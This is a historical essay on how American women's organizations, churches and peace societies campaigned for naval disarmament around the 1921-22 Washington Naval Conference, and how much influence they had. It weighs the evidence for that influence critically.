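The public got a set of rules instead of fewer submarines. Elihu Root, one of the American delegates, proposed that submarines obey the same law as surface ships when they stopped merchant vessels, and that no power use them to destroy commerce. The delegates worked through his resolutions in January and put them into a separate treaty, which all five powers signed on 6 February. The rules never came into force because the treaty required every signatory to ratify it and France never did.

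## Women's organizations and the newly won vote

Women throughout the United States gained the vote on 26 August 1920, less than four months before Borah introduced his resolution. Some already had it, including those in Borah's state of Idaho, who had been voting since 1896. Millions of others voted for the first time in the presidential election that November. Nearly every state counted men's and women's ballots together, so politicians could not tell how the new voters had voted. Carrie Chapman Catt, who had led the suffrage campaign, said in her *Radio Address* (1925) that there had been only four elections since the amendment.

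Women's leaders could use that uncertainty while it lasted. Catt's suffrage association had several million members, and it left behind local branches and experienced lobbyists. Its successor, the League of Women Voters, was far smaller. More than 100,000 women joined just after the suffrage victory, according to a ProQuest guide to the League's papers. When League officers visited a congressman in 1921, he could not know whether other women would vote as the officers advised.

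### Harriet Connor Brown and the military budget

On 11 January 1921 Harriet Connor Brown testified to the House Committee on Military Affairs on behalf of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Jane Addams was the league's international president, and its American section had been the Woman's Peace Party until 1919, according to 1914-1918-online. The committee dealt with the army, not the navy, and Brown talked mostly about money.

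She brought a circular chart that she called the "appropriation pie". Brown's *Testimony Before the Committee on Military Affairs, House of Representatives* (1921) includes the figures behind it. Excluding the post office, Congress had appropriated about $4.2 billion for the year ending in June 1921, an average of $40 per person. Past wars took 68 percent of that, the army and navy 20 percent, and everything else the government did 12 percent. Brown did not want to cut the 68 percent, which included pensions, care for wounded veterans and interest on the war debt. She called these debts of honor. Congress was planning a budget bureau to save money, but she argued that it could find savings only in the 12 percent, so members who wanted lower taxes would have to give less to the army and navy.

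The chart made the burden of past wars look more permanent than it was. Almost a quarter of the year's total, $1.025 billion, came from the government's wartime control of the railroads, and that item disappeared from the next year's estimates. Brown had a stronger argument when she discussed those estimates, in which the two armed services together asked for $1.55 billion, up from $856 million.

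Brown asked the committee to cut army spending to a minimum and to give nothing to the Chemical Warfare Service, which developed poison gas. She wanted an international disarmament conference in Washington that spring and an end to plans for compulsory military training. Her "special pet reform" was to take civilian work such as mapmaking and river dredging away from the armed services.

She also said that women's votes had not elected the present Congress, and threatened that women would spend the next two years working for one pledged to disarmament. Her first claim was not quite true of the chairman she was addressing, Julius Kahn. He represented San Francisco, and California women had had the vote since 1911.

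Kahn did not seem worried. He told Brown that Congress had already cut the War Department's last request from $995 million to $392 million. When she asked for a conference, he answered, "I think we are all in favor of that." The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a resolution authorizing Wilson to invite all nations to a conference. *Urges Wilson to Aid Disarmament* reports that every member voted for it, although the Democrats complained that adopting it then might embarrass the president. Brown's request for a conference therefore had support in the House before women began their mass meetings. Her demands about money and gas met more resistance. One member told her that chemists were looking for a gas that would put a man out of action for a day without hurting him, and asked whether she would rather have him killed.

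### The Easter meetings

Campaigners in Washington founded the Women's Committee for World Disarmament in March 1921, with Emma Wold as its chair. The Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Women's Committee for World Disarmament Collected Records* describes its purpose as directing the public's political power at the president and Congress. The committee wanted an international conference and lower military spending. Its records in the collection fill only a quarter of an inch of shelf space, and it is hard to tell from them how many members it had or who funded it.

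The committee started at a good time, because the new Congress had yet to take up the naval bill that had just lapsed. On Easter Sunday, 27 March, the committee held a mass meeting in Washington that asked Harding to call a conference. Organizers announced that women were holding similar meetings in fifteen states at the same time, according to *Harding Asked to Call Powers to Conference*, a report in a Utah newspaper. The cable that reached New Zealand, reproduced by Papers Past, reported those meetings as fact. Neither report gives an attendance figure for any of the meetings.

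Florence Kelley, a veteran campaigner for factory laws, presided. She called the meetings a spontaneous uprising of women on the first Easter on which they had power. Same-day meetings in fifteen states took some organizing, but her point about the vote would have been clear to Congress. The journalist Ida Clyde Clarke asked more bluntly what sort of deal the men were trying to put over on women, and said women were now willing to help straighten out the tangle.

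Borah again called for an agreement with Britain and Japan. He told the meeting that the cost of armaments was breaking the ties between peoples and their governments, and he called those who had drawn up the naval program "sedulous" patrons of Bolshevism. Within a few years, supporters of a large army were making much the same charge against women's organizations.

According to the cable, Borah also claimed that the five main powers spent $16.4 billion on their armed forces in 1920, more than in the fourteen years before the war. That looks far too high. The Women's International League published figures in the autumn for four of the five countries in 1920–21, and these total between two and three billion dollars, depending on exchange rates. Borah may have included the cost of the last war, or his figure may have been garbled in the cable.

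Like Brown, Representative James Frear of Wisconsin described the cost in household terms, saying that the naval bill reported to the Senate in the previous Congress would have cost every American family $25. He expected sensational headlines about Japanese plans to seize Hawaii and the Philippines until Congress passed a new naval bill.

The speakers and supporters all wanted a conference, but they disagreed about whether the country should disarm without an agreement. William Jennings Bryan, three times the Democratic candidate for president, telegraphed that he favored disarmament by agreement if possible and "by our example if necessary". Borah told the same meeting that agreement with the other naval powers was the only way. A speaker from the American Federation of Labor said the country could not disarm while other nations were armed. The meeting did not have to settle the disagreement,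 because it asked the president only to bring the powers together.

In a 1921 letter quoted in Women in Peace's *Emma Wold*, Wold wrote that "the women took hold" at a time when men felt it was futile to do anything about disarmament. Her claim is unfair to Borah and to the newspapers that had been campaigning all winter, but it better describes the weeks around Easter, when Congress was out of session.

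### Deputations, petitions and large numbers

On a Monday that spring, according to *No Reduction of Armaments*, the League of Women Voters and prominent members of other women's organizations gave Harding a resolution urging him and Congress to do their "utmost" to secure cooperation with other governments in reducing armaments as soon as possible. Later that day, the Women's Committee presented him with a petition for an international conference.

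The League of Women Voters had local members study a question and took a position once they agreed, according to the encyclopedia article *League of Women Voters*. That may explain why its resolution was mildly worded. The resolution did not name any countries or ships, and a senator who wanted a large navy could have accepted it.

Members of the Women's Committee came away saying that Harding planned no steps toward a disarmament agreement until the country was technically at peace. The Senate had rejected the Versailles treaty, so the United States was still legally at war with Germany.

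Local clubs sent petitions through their senators and representatives. On 10 August Senator Edwin Ladd presented one from Women's Nonpartisan Club No. 37 of Williston, North Dakota, which opposed further increases in military spending and favored a disarmament conference. The Congressional Record gives it a single sentence, among petitions about Sunday observance and a tariff to protect the film industry. The Senate sent it to the Foreign Relations Committee. It came too late to affect the decision, because Congress had already requested a conference and Harding issued the formal invitation the next day. The petition shows that the campaign reached a town in northwestern North Dakota, but the entry gives no number of members or signatures, so it doesn't indicate how many people there supported the campaign.

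The National Council of Women, a federation of women's organizations, claimed to represent the largest number of women. In its *Resolutions by the Delegates of the Biennial Session* (1921), passed in Philadelphia the day before the conference opened, the delegates thanked Harding and claimed to represent ten million organized women, which would have been about a third of all adult women in the country. The figure was the council's own, and a woman who belonged to a church society, a temperance union and a literary club could easily be counted three times. Few of the ten million had voted on the resolution. The delegates specifically asked the powers to suspend all naval building programs until they reached an agreement, and the next morning Charles Evans Hughes proposed a ten-year halt to building capital ships.

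### How far to disarm

The Women's International League wanted much more than a limit on capital ships. Its *Manifesto on Disarmament*, issued in October 1921, described universal total disarmament as the only sure guarantee of peace. It also welcomed the Washington conference as a chance for the three largest naval powers to lead the way, and members in each country were to press their governments to support it.

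Its members did not always keep to the official position. The American section considered a campaign against chemical weapons alone futile, according to the editors' introduction to *Statement of Mrs. Harriet Connor Brown* (1921), a shortened reprint of the January testimony. Brown had nonetheless singled out the Chemical Warfare Service for abolition. At a later hearing, she asked the government only to return the army to its prewar size.

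A different group of women joined the General Committee on the Limitation of Armament, alongside trade union leaders, clergy and academics. Its *Declaration and Membership* rejected unilateral disarmament, saying that it would only weaken the country's power to protect democracy. It held that disarmament could work only by international agreement and that even then it would not remove the causes of war. The listed members include Wold, Catt and Maud Wood Park, the president of the League of Women Voters, but not Addams or Kelley. As a member, Wold, who chaired the Women's Committee for World Disarmament, had signed a statement that ruled out disarming "by our example", the course Bryan had recommended to her committee's meeting in March.

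The differences became more visible once the conference had produced results. On 11 December the Women's International League held a meeting at Washington's Masonic Temple, with Addams presiding. The Washington Herald's *Parade of 500 Women Climax of Peace Plea* (1921) reported an audience of more than 1,000 men and women. Afterwards about 500 women marched by torchlight past the White House to the Pan American Building, where the conference's committees met. Addams carried a banner reading "Thou Shalt Not Kill". Other banners called for complete universal disarmament and opposed giving a single soldier, sailor or dollar to war.

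Newspapers disagreed about the purpose of the march. The Herald presented it as the spontaneous end of a peace meeting and noted that one resolution, asking for more nations at future conferences, was not meant as criticism of the Washington conference. *Mass Meeting Demands All Nations in Alliance* (1921), another newspaper's report, says several hundred men and women marched to protest against the proposed four-power treaty for the Pacific, which the meeting had condemned as an alliance. Addams took a position between these two accounts in an interview with the Herald. She approved of scrapping warships, mainly because it was a beginning, but she was "not at all certain" about the four-power treaty and thought it needed careful study. Borah could have used the marchers' support against the treaty, but he disliked it for entangling the United States with three other powers, while many of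 them objected that it left the other nations out.

In *Ways of the Japanese*, a correspondent for the Melbourne *Argus* complained that the women made "impossible demands", such as scrapping the whole American fleet or threatening to foreclose on the Allies' war debts. He still thought their work in organizing public opinion had done more good than harm. Kelley made a milder proposal at the December meeting, suggesting that the United States exchange the $10 billion Europe owed it for $10 billion worth of disarmament.

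### The Daughters of the American Revolution

The Daughters of the American Revolution, a society for women descended from people who had supported American independence, lent the conference its building, Memorial Continental Hall. Anne Rogers Minor, its president general, told members to follow the proceedings closely but not to join the demonstrations. In *A Message From the President General*, published in November 1921, she warned that poorly considered public pressure might confuse the delegates' work. She asked members to keep a "sane, calm attitude" and trust the delegates.

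Minor feared another war as much as the campaigners did. She thought it would probably wipe out civilization and might end the human race. But she argued that peace had to come before disarmament, because no nation would give up its weapons while a neighbor was planning revenge. She wanted the United States to join an association of nations and make it known that it would use its full power to oppose any repetition of 1914. That would have committed the country to far more than Borah could accept, and it was close to what France wanted before it would discuss cutting its army.

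Minor offered Hughes nearly ideal public support, because her members would explain the conference to their neighbors without telling the delegation what to do. The Women's International League wanted to push the delegation further than it meant to go, which made the League less useful to the government but gave it more reason to campaign.

### Women among the official advisers

When Harding decided to appoint citizen advisers, campaigners tried to influence his choice. Lucia Ames Mead, a Massachusetts peace lecturer, wrote to him recommending Addams but did not expect to succeed. In *Lucia Ames Mead to Jane Addams, October 13, 1921*, she predicted that he would choose "safe Republicans" such as Alice Ames Winter. Mead ruled herself out because she had campaigned for the League of Nations.

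She was right about Winter, the president of the General Federation of Women's Clubs, who became one of the four women on the Advisory Committee. The *Argus* correspondent named Eleanor Franklin Egan, a journalist, as the leader of the four and credited them with keeping the public informed. Their influence on policy was probably small, like that of the committee as a whole.

Mead offered to spend the weeks before Christmas in Washington talking to reporters, advisers and members of Congress if somebody paid for her travel and a small room. She had no official standing, but by early December, in the middle of the negotiations, she and a colleague had seen Harding, and she had then seen Secretary of State Hughes alone, according to *Lucia Ames Mead to Jane Addams, December 2, 1921*. Among other things, she and her colleague wanted the State Department to send someone to confer with the League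 of Nations' disarmament commission. The campaign had little money, and in her October letter Mead feared that the peace groups could not afford to rent a house as a joint headquarters.

### The charge of subversion

The campaigners still faced opposition after the conference. John Weeks, Harding's secretary of war, toured the country to defend the National Defense Act of 1920, which provided for a peacetime army of 280,000 men. He attacked the women who opposed it and encouraged officers to do the same. Amos Fries, the head of the Chemical Warfare Service that Brown had wanted to abolish, was one of the officers who did. Kathryn Kish Sklar and Helen Baker describe the campaign in *How Did Women Peace Activists respond to "Red Scare" Attacks* (1998).

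In May 1923 Lucia Maxwell, the librarian of Fries's service, produced a chart with lines linking women's organizations to people listed as radicals. Its heading described the pacifist movement as an integral part of international socialism. Henry Ford's newspaper, the *Dearborn Independent*, published a version as Maxwell's *Spider Web Chart* (1924). Catt replied with *Poison Propaganda* (1924), and the main joint lobby of women's organizations threatened Weeks with reprisals from twelve million women. According to Freeman's *The Spider Web Chart* (1995), he admitted that the chart contained errors and ordered it destroyed. One error was the inclusion of the Daughters of the American Revolution. Under new leaders in the mid-1920s, that society drew up its own blacklist of speakers, over some members' objections.

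Sklar and Baker report that, beyond the verbal attacks, military investigators often followed members of the Women's International League, and people broke into its New York office for its files. The organization's survival is better evidence of its members' stubbornness than of its credibility, since a group can keep its core supporters while losing everyone else. Sklar and Baker, however, see that survival as proof of credibility. ProQuest's guide describes the League of Women Voters as facing both a shrinking membership and red-baiting in 1924, but it does not say that one caused the other.

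Freeman points to a clearer loss, the end of the Sheppard-Towner Act, through which women's organizations had won federal money in 1921 for the health of mothers and infants. When the funding came up for renewal in 1926, opponents had the chart read into the Congressional Record. After a Senate filibuster, Congress renewed the program for only two more years, and it ended in 1929. Doctors had opposed the program from the start, so the chart does not account for the whole defeat.

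Conservative women also organized for a strong military. Erickson (2004) found that for decades up to forty women's patriotic organizations met in Washington each year. Winter had once written that the will to peace was probably the only thing on which all American women would agree (quoted in Women in Peace, *Alice Ames Winter*). They may well have agreed on that, but they disagreed about whether a large army threatened peace or protected it.

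### What women's pressure changed

Access to the president is weak evidence of influence. Harding met women's disarmament delegations that spring, but on 6 April he also met sixty members of the National Woman's Party, who wanted equal legal rights. According to Ms. Magazine, they too left confident that he was on their side. The White House evidently wanted to stay on good terms with the new voters, and it could do that without doing what they asked.

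The sequence of events in Congress does not suggest panic about women's votes either. The Senate's naval committee and the House leaders kept resisting Borah's amendment after the Easter meetings, and members became cautious only when they had to vote on the record. Women were about half of the people who might have punished a vote against the conference. But taxpayers and churchgoers also wanted the conference, and many of them were women, so no one has a way to separate the effects of these groups.

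Harding's timing fits the answer he gave the women's deputations in the spring. On 2 July he signed Congress's joint resolution ending the state of war with Germany, and six days later the State Department sent its first inquiries to the other powers. The House had approved Borah's amendment days before, so that vote, rather than the peace resolution, may have prompted him to act. But if Harding meant what he told the deputations, their visits did not make him act sooner.

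The case that women's groups affected the army is somewhat stronger. Congress refused the large force the War Department wanted, and by the time of Brown's later hearing the House was considering a bill for 115,000 enlisted men. Freeman attributes the refusal to war-weariness and the influence of progressive and pacifist groups, including the Women's International League. Weeks's attacks suggest that he thought these women had done him some harm, or at least that they were convenient to blame. However, Kahn's committee had been making deep cuts before Brown testified, and the Chemical Warfare Service survived.

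The four places on the Advisory Committee are easier to connect with the vote. Harding needed the advisers to look representative of the country, and after August 1920 an all-male committee would not have. He did not apply the same standard to the American delegation, whose four members were all men.

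## Churches, peace societies and their joint council

Ministers could address an audience every Sunday on a subject they chose, without having to call mass meetings as women's groups did. In 1921 the Federal Council of the Churches of Christ in America, which about thirty Protestant denominations had set up in 1908, was the main body trying to persuade congregations to support naval disarmament.

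### The national office and the congregations

The Federal Council had no authority over ministers, because each denomination governed itself. But it had a national office on East 22nd Street in New York, specialist commissions and a way to reach ministers by mail. Charles Macfarland ran the office. Sidney Gulick, who had spent about 25 years as a missionary in Japan, was secretary of the Commission on International Justice and Goodwill, which dealt with foreign affairs.

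To start a campaign, the office wrote a pamphlet and mailed it to ministers with sermon topics and a program for a week of meetings. Ministers who approved preached on one of the topics and perhaps held a study class. Their congregations might then vote on a resolution and send it to the White House or the local congressman. Denominations also passed resolutions at their regular conventions. Most of the work was local and unpaid, so a small staff could run a national campaign if enough ministers cooperated.

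The council began pressing the churches early in 1921, according to *A Warless World*, a 1922 article by the Melbourne Age's New York correspondent. In its first appeals, the council discussed the cost of war and argued that it was time to work for a world without war. The correspondent wrote that churches in some states ran campaigns much like election campaigns, and that thousands of petitions reached the White House.

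Individual petitions looked modest. In June, a church in Macon, Georgia, voted for a conference of five powers. The congregation of the First Parish Church in West Roxbury, a district of Boston, asked for a meeting of the leading nations to discuss disarmament. The Congressional Record lists that resolution in mid-July, just before a request from brass manufacturers and another about the duty on macaroni. By then Harding had signed Borah's request into law. The entry attributes the resolution to the whole congregation and does not give the number of voters or members.

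### The Chicago congress

In April 1921 a second church body, the World Alliance for International Friendship Through the Churches, invited delegates to a national congress on arms reduction in Chicago from 17 to 19 May (*Announcement of Congress on Reduction of Armaments, April 1921*, 1921). It combined the congress with the annual meeting of its American branch. The Alliance had 24 national councils, including British, Japanese, French and Italian councils.

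The Church Peace Union was on the guest list. The Wilson Quarterly's *America's Peace Movement 1900-1986* describes it as an organization of antiwar clergymen started with a $2 million gift from Andrew Carnegie shortly before the First World War. Frederick Lynch, who headed it then, had become the World Alliance's educational secretary by 1921. Gulick was the Alliance's secretary for relations with Asia, and Macfarland sat on its executive committee. To some extent the same few men ran all three organizations, though each organization could petition the president.

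The tentative program for the congress on reducing armaments had little about armaments. One evening session dealt with the subject by name, and Charles Aked, a minister, was to call disarmament the hope of the world. Jane Addams was to speak on American naval policy in the Pacific, in a morning session otherwise devoted to relations with China and Japan. Other sessions covered Mexico, America's responsibilities abroad and Christian unity, and William Jennings Bryan was to speak on the last evening. Borah wanted to deal with ships first and disputes in the Pacific later. The churchmen discussed the two together, and in this respect Harding's August invitation was closer to their program than Borah's resolution was.

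One page of the announcement quoted eight people in favor of cutting armaments. Five were military or naval officers, and none was a clergyman. General John Pershing, who had commanded the American army in France, said that no nation could reduce its arms unless all did. Herbert Hoover, by then Harding's commerce secretary, called it an inconceivable folly to spend money on battleships while people were starving. Joseph Kenworthy, a British naval officer and member of Parliament, wanted every warship in the world taken out to deep water on the same day and sunk with a religious ceremony.

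The page also printed Borah's claim that the five main powers had spent $16,442,251,101 on their armed forces in 1920, so the New Zealand cable that reported his Easter speech had not garbled the figure. *The Christian Crusade for a Warless World* (Gulick, 1922), a study book for church groups, put the total for 38 nations in 1920–21 at about $5.3 billion, less than a third of Borah's figure for five. Church members who kept both publications would have had two conflicting, official-looking totals.

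The guest list names thirty constituent bodies of the Federal Council, among them northern and southern Methodists and Presbyterians and four Black denominations. The Southern Baptists are missing and the United Lutheran Church appears separately, so the Melbourne correspondent was wrong to write that the council included all the Protestant churches of the United States and Canada. The World Alliance also planned to invite Catholics, Jews, Unitarians, women's clubs, student groups, most of the older peace societies and one "Representative of Labor".

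The congress met during the Senate's fight over the naval bill, about a week before the Senate adopted Borah's amendment. Senators could have read about the congress in their newspapers, but nothing connects it to a particular vote. The clergy who took a petition to Harding in June had a more direct chance to influence policy, and he accepted Borah's wording within about a week. But he was also facing a naval bill that he could not delay for long, so the petition may not explain his decision.

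### Prayers, pamphlets and a second call

Harding's summer invitations gave the churches the conference they had been asking for. Their autumn campaign aimed instead to make it hard for the delegates to go home without an agreement. In a statement to the religious press, Gulick said he wanted a Christian public opinion strong enough to make good results possible. The Witness (1921), an Episcopal weekly, printed the statement on 5 November, a week before the delegates met.

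Gulick conceded that the council's call to prayer had so far had "only a limited circulation", but said the response already covered the country. He named four states where the churches were organizing (Massachusetts, Pennsylvania, Ohio and California) and 21 cities where committees were at work or making plans. Atlanta was the only listed city in the former Confederacy. The list may only record who had replied by then, but it is consistent with the absence of the Southern Baptists.

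The council printed a 16-page appeal. The Melbourne correspondent reported that the council sent it to 250,000 Protestant clergymen and asked them to hold a week of special meetings from Sunday, 6 November. The suggested topics began with the vision of a warless world, followed by the burden of armaments, the reasons nations built them and the problems before the conference. Congregations were to pray for the conference that Sunday and hold services again on Armistice Day, 11 November, when Harding had asked the whole country for two minutes of silent prayer. The government buried the Unknown Soldier at Arlington on the same day. A minister who used the council's program would have been joining a national ceremony, which even ministers who disliked politics in church could do comfortably.

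The Witness also printed a model prayer. It gave thanks for a growing conviction that nations could abolish war, confessed to having relied too easily on force, and asked for peaceful ways of settling every dispute. It called reducing armaments "a first step toward a warless world" but mentioned no ratio, tonnage or treaty that people might have objected to.

The council was also trying to reach the public abroad. A few days earlier, churchmen from China, Japan, France, Switzerland and Italy had met two Americans at its New York office to discuss praying and working together for limits on armaments. The Witness stressed that the Japanese and Chinese representatives sat side by side. The visitors all said that America had to lead.

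Hughes presented his plan to scrap warships on 12 November, and within five days the council was using it to raise money. Finley (1921), in *John Huston Finley to Jane Addams, November 17, 1921*, told Addams that the plan "was made possible by the nation-wide insistent demand of the people". Finley, a former New York State commissioner of education, was writing on the Federal Council's letterhead. The council was issuing a Second Call to churches, presumably 150,000 of them (the letter has "150,00"), asking them to keep up the pressure until the conference adopted the plan and Congress acted on it.

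Finley's program was mostly educational. The council would publish a pamphlet on the Pacific and the Far East with a study course, revise an existing pamphlet, promote discussion in the churches and continue its publicity in the newspapers. The council would also keep in touch with church bodies abroad by letter and cable, so that the delegates would hear from the public of every country involved. The program would cost $50,000, or about 33 cents for each church.

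On 16 December the Executive Committee of the Federal Council of the Churches of Christ in America adopted a longer statement, *A declaration of ideals and policy looking toward a warless world* (1921). Its best-known part was a creed of ten short articles, each beginning with "We believe". The council sent the creed to the churches, and Gulick used it as the framework for his study book the following year.

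Only the creed's ninth article dealt with armaments, and it called for "a sweeping reduction" by all nations. The churches declared in the seventh that all nations should associate permanently for peace, and in the eighth they supported international courts and arbitration. The creed did not mention the League of Nations, which Borah had spent two years fighting, so a church member could sign it while opposing American entry. But the creed's general direction differed from Borah's.

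Two other articles called for removing unjust racial barriers and for international policies that secured equal justice for all races. Gulick took these as practical commitments. His book treats peace in the Pacific as more than a matter of battleships, with sections on the treaty rights of foreigners, immigration and the treatment of Japanese residents in the United States. To keep pacifists and other Christians together, the foreword left aside whether a Christian could fight in a future war and called for everyone to work on international institutions that might prevent one.

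After the conference ended in February 1922, the council mailed the churches a four-page summary of the treaties and resolutions, along with an appeal to press the Senate to approve the treaties promptly.

Catholic and Jewish bodies joined this last campaign. The Melbourne correspondent thought they had been active mainly after the conference began. The National Catholic Welfare Council, the American bishops' joint agency, sent out a letter saying the conference as a whole had worked for world peace. The United Synagogue of America, an association of Conservative congregations, prayed for the Senate to consent to the treaties. These statements brought the campaign support from religious communities that the Federal Council could not claim to represent, and they were too mild to commit anyone to the Protestant creed. The naval treaty needed little help in the Senate. The Four-Power Treaty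 passed with only four votes to spare, so letters from churches might have mattered there, but the correspondent named no senator they had persuaded.

### The National Council for Limitation of Armaments

On 8 September 1921, a month after Harding's formal invitation, representatives of seventeen national organizations met in Washington and formed the National Council for Limitation of Armaments. They came from farmers' and women's groups, Protestant, Catholic and Jewish bodies, the Quakers, the National Education Association and the American Union Against Militarism. Individuals could not join. The council was meant to be a clearinghouse for its member organizations, promote the conference and try to slow American naval building, according to the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *National Council for Prevention of War Records*.

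It is less clear who called the meeting. According to one modern account, the Council on Foreign Relations did so after publishing a study of the League of Nations' failure to bring about disarmament. That would be surprising, since the group had incorporated only at the end of July and was mainly a discussion club for New York lawyers, bankers and professors. The name may be a mistake for the Foreign Policy Association, a more public organization that later worked with the National Council, but that is a guess.

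Neither of Swarthmore's descriptions of the council's papers names a convener. The shorter one, the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *National Council for Limitation of Armaments Collected Records*, says that the Friends Disarmament Council, a Quaker body, was influential in the group. The council's first office was the parlor of a Quaker meeting house on I Street in Washington, and its first executive secretary had become a Quaker that year. These details are good evidence that Quakers kept the council going in its first weeks, but they don't show that Quakers sent the invitations.

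The council appointed Frederick Libby as its secretary in October. The son of a country doctor in Maine, he had been a Congregational minister for seven years and a teacher at Phillips Exeter Academy for seven more. He was already a pacifist when he went to Europe during the war to do relief work for the Quakers, and seeing the war's effects convinced him to become a Quaker himself.

Libby began with a staff of two, and within a few weeks he moved the office to a large house at 532 17th Street. This gave the peace groups a joint headquarters, which Lucia Ames Mead had feared in October they could not afford. The council set up a bureau to provide speakers for meetings around the country. In Washington it held "International Forums", where prominent people attending the conference spoke to the public. In December it asked supporters to make this "a great peace Christmas".

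It also distributed literature, including *The Next War*, a short 1921 book by the journalist Will Irwin. Irwin argued that aircraft, poison gas and submarines had changed war so much that another one would destroy civilization. This gave speakers an urgent argument for disarmament that did not depend on taxes. The book also gave them figures, some of which Gulick borrowed for his church study book. One table he took from Irwin showed the American national debt rising from about $1 billion in 1913 to $25 billion in 1920. Gulick also compared Irwin's estimate of about 4.4 million men killed in nine earlier wars with another writer's figure of nearly 13 million soldiers killed in the First World War.

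Irwin's argument fitted the conference's agenda rather poorly. He most feared gas and aircraft, and a treaty limiting battleships would leave the powers free to build as many bombers as they liked. The book was still useful to campaigners, because a reader frightened of the next war would probably support any agreement that seemed to make it less likely.

Member groups used the council's house for their own business. On 12 December two leaders of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom wrote from there to the *Washington Post* about its report of their mass meeting and torchlight march the night before. Balch and Mead (1921), in *Emily Greene Balch and Lucia Ames Mead to the Editor*, said the march had been a protest against war and preparation for war, not against the conference. They also corrected smaller errors, such as a speech the paper had attributed to a woman who was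 not there.

Their letter supports the newspaper that described the march as friendly to the conference, although organizers who wanted to keep the delegation's goodwill would naturally describe it that way. The letter went out under the heading of a council formed to limit armaments. The meeting's resolutions covered submarines, gas and naval bases, but also money for Russia, a delay in American claims against Austria, an amnesty for political offenders and the use of the new international court. Someone who disliked an amnesty for wartime dissenters could easily have held the whole coalition responsible for it.

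Organized labor was almost absent from Libby's coalition; the Women's Trade Union League was the only labor group among the seventeen founders. Samuel Gompers, the president of the American Federation of Labor, started a separate organization, the General Committee on the Limitation of Armament, by inviting 150 selected people to a conference at Washington's Hotel Lafayette on 18 and 19 October. The federation had nearly four million members, more than most of the groups in Libby's coalition.

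Gompers had strongly supported the war and had campaigned against pacifist influence in the unions, so he may not have wanted to work under a pacifist secretary. His committee was also more deferential, promising to focus public opinion in full harmony with the president's call. The program its governing board adopted on 22 November praised Hughes's plan but called it only a first step. The committee wanted to hold the administration to its pledge to bring the nations into some permanent relationship, an aim it shared with the Federal Council. People who wanted to help the conference that autumn could write to either of two joint committees, which had nearly identical names and offices in the same city.

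The National Council continued after the conference, unlike many campaigns formed for a single event. In January 1922 it replaced "Limitation" with "Reduction" in its name and began campaigning for ratification of the treaties. That autumn it decided to become permanent as the National Council for Prevention of War. By 1936 it had 61 full-time workers.

### Counting twelve million people

The Advisory Committee, the citizens attached to the American delegation, had received resolutions and correspondence from 12 million people by 15 December 1921, according to its Committee on General Information. The overwhelming majority favored reducing naval armaments. The conference had more than seven weeks left, so this was not a final total.

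The 1920 census counted about 106 million people in the United States. Twelve million would have been 11 percent of them, or about a fifth of the adults, and nearly half the number who voted in the 1920 presidential election, which was roughly 27 million.

The committee cannot have received 12 million letters, because that would have meant about 350,000 a day between the opening of the conference and 15 December. The figure probably includes the members of organizations that sent in resolutions. The claim refers to correspondence and resolutions from 12 million people, and the clerks could credit each organization's resolution with all its members.

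This method can produce very large totals from very little mail. If the clerks accepted the National Council of Women's claim to ten million members, a single sheet of paper could account for five sixths of the total. The Federal Council could have added even more. By 1923 it claimed 20 million adult members in 125,000 congregations, according to Time, and the Melbourne correspondent put its following at 25 million. Its Executive Committee adopted the declaration on a warless world the day after the December count. If the clerks had counted that declaration the same way, their total of Americans for disarmament could have more than doubled.

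Some people would have been counted several times, as in the women's ten million, and others would not have known they had been counted. The people who voted on these resolutions were convention delegates, committee members or whoever came to church that evening.

No one involved had much reason to choose a smaller number. The campaigners wanted to show that they spoke for the country, and Harding's administration wanted to show that the country supported its delegation. The advisers were not very independent either. Raza points out that ten of the 21 were current or former government or military officials, and that all of them were white.

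The count is still good evidence of wide agreement, because large organizations usually avoid resolutions that will cause a quarrel among their members, and a great many of them supported this one. It is much weaker evidence of how many people cared enough to press the government, and those people are the constituency that worries a politician. A count of individual letters and signatures would have helped show this, but the figure of 12 million does not list them separately.

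### What the churches could claim

The Melbourne correspondent doubted that Harding would have called the conference without pressure from the churches. He also wrote that politicians feared no class of people more than united church members, and that people generally believed the churches could get whatever they really went after. Within a few sentences, however, he more cautiously called the churches "one of the determining causes" and described the invitation as partly the result of their work.

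His most detailed evidence also comes too late to support his largest claim, because the 16-page appeal, the November services, the creed and the ratification campaign all came after Harding had issued the invitations. For the period before July, he describes appeals, denominational resolutions and petitions but gives no dates or totals. Finley's statement in his letter that public demand had made Hughes's plan possible is also weak evidence, because he was asking for money and a donor is more likely to give to a campaign that has just succeeded.

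The correspondent also claimed, without giving an example, that letters and telegrams sent at the Federal Council's prompting had more than once led the conference to revise its purpose. In the dispute over submarines, however, the American delegation chose to keep them despite many letters calling for their abolition.

Better evidence comes from inside the delegation. Raza cites Theodore Roosevelt Jr.'s diary for two decisions that rested on public opinion: the structure of the Four-Power Treaty and the rejection of a British request to adjust the tonnage ratio. But the diary, as Raza reports it, refers to public opinion in general, so Roosevelt could as easily have been thinking of editorials or the Senate as of Methodist petitions.

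Among modern historians, Neil Earle has dealt most directly with this part of the campaign. His *Public opinion for peace* (1998), published in the *Journal of Church and State*, studies the tactics of peace activists at the conference. Raza describes the article as focusing on church-based activists, including their extensive media campaign, rather than on the diplomats. The pamphlets and fundraising letters confirm that this campaign took place. But a history of tactics can show that the churches were busy and skillful without showing that Harding or Hughes would have acted differently if the churches had stayed quiet. Historians would need evidence of the two men's reasons to show that.

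Conwell's dissertation *Opinion-Makers and Foreign Policy* (1977), which covers clergy among other groups in the 1920s, states that their influence "cannot be measured". That is probably too strict, since a diary entry or a letter from Hughes could settle a particular case. More usefully, Conwell found that the churchmen were firm about the goal of peace but hesitant about the means, and held back from the League and the World Court because neither was ideal.

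This helps explain why 1921 went so well for them. Borah and Congress had made a simple request for a conference, and Hughes then supplied an exact plan that named the ships. Ministers could ask their congregations to support what the government was already proposing without having to agree on a ratio among themselves, and few congregants had a reason to object.

The churches faced determined opponents in two later campaigns, and their numbers were not enough to win. In 1923 the Federal Council asked its congregations to support Harding's proposal to join the World Court, which it called a moral question, not a political one. It had much the same network as in 1921 and a Republican president on its side. The Senate agreed in 1926 only on conditions that the court's other members would not accept in full, and the United States never joined. On immigration, Gulick wanted fair treatment for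 the Japanese, but Congress passed a law in 1924 that shut them out.

In the introduction to his study book, published in September 1922, Gulick wrote that the sense of international responsibility widespread during the conference had already subsided. He observed that many Americans now thought such questions were for the administration and Congress to handle. He proposed a new national education campaign and put discussion questions for study groups at the back of the book.

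## Whether public pressure caused the conference

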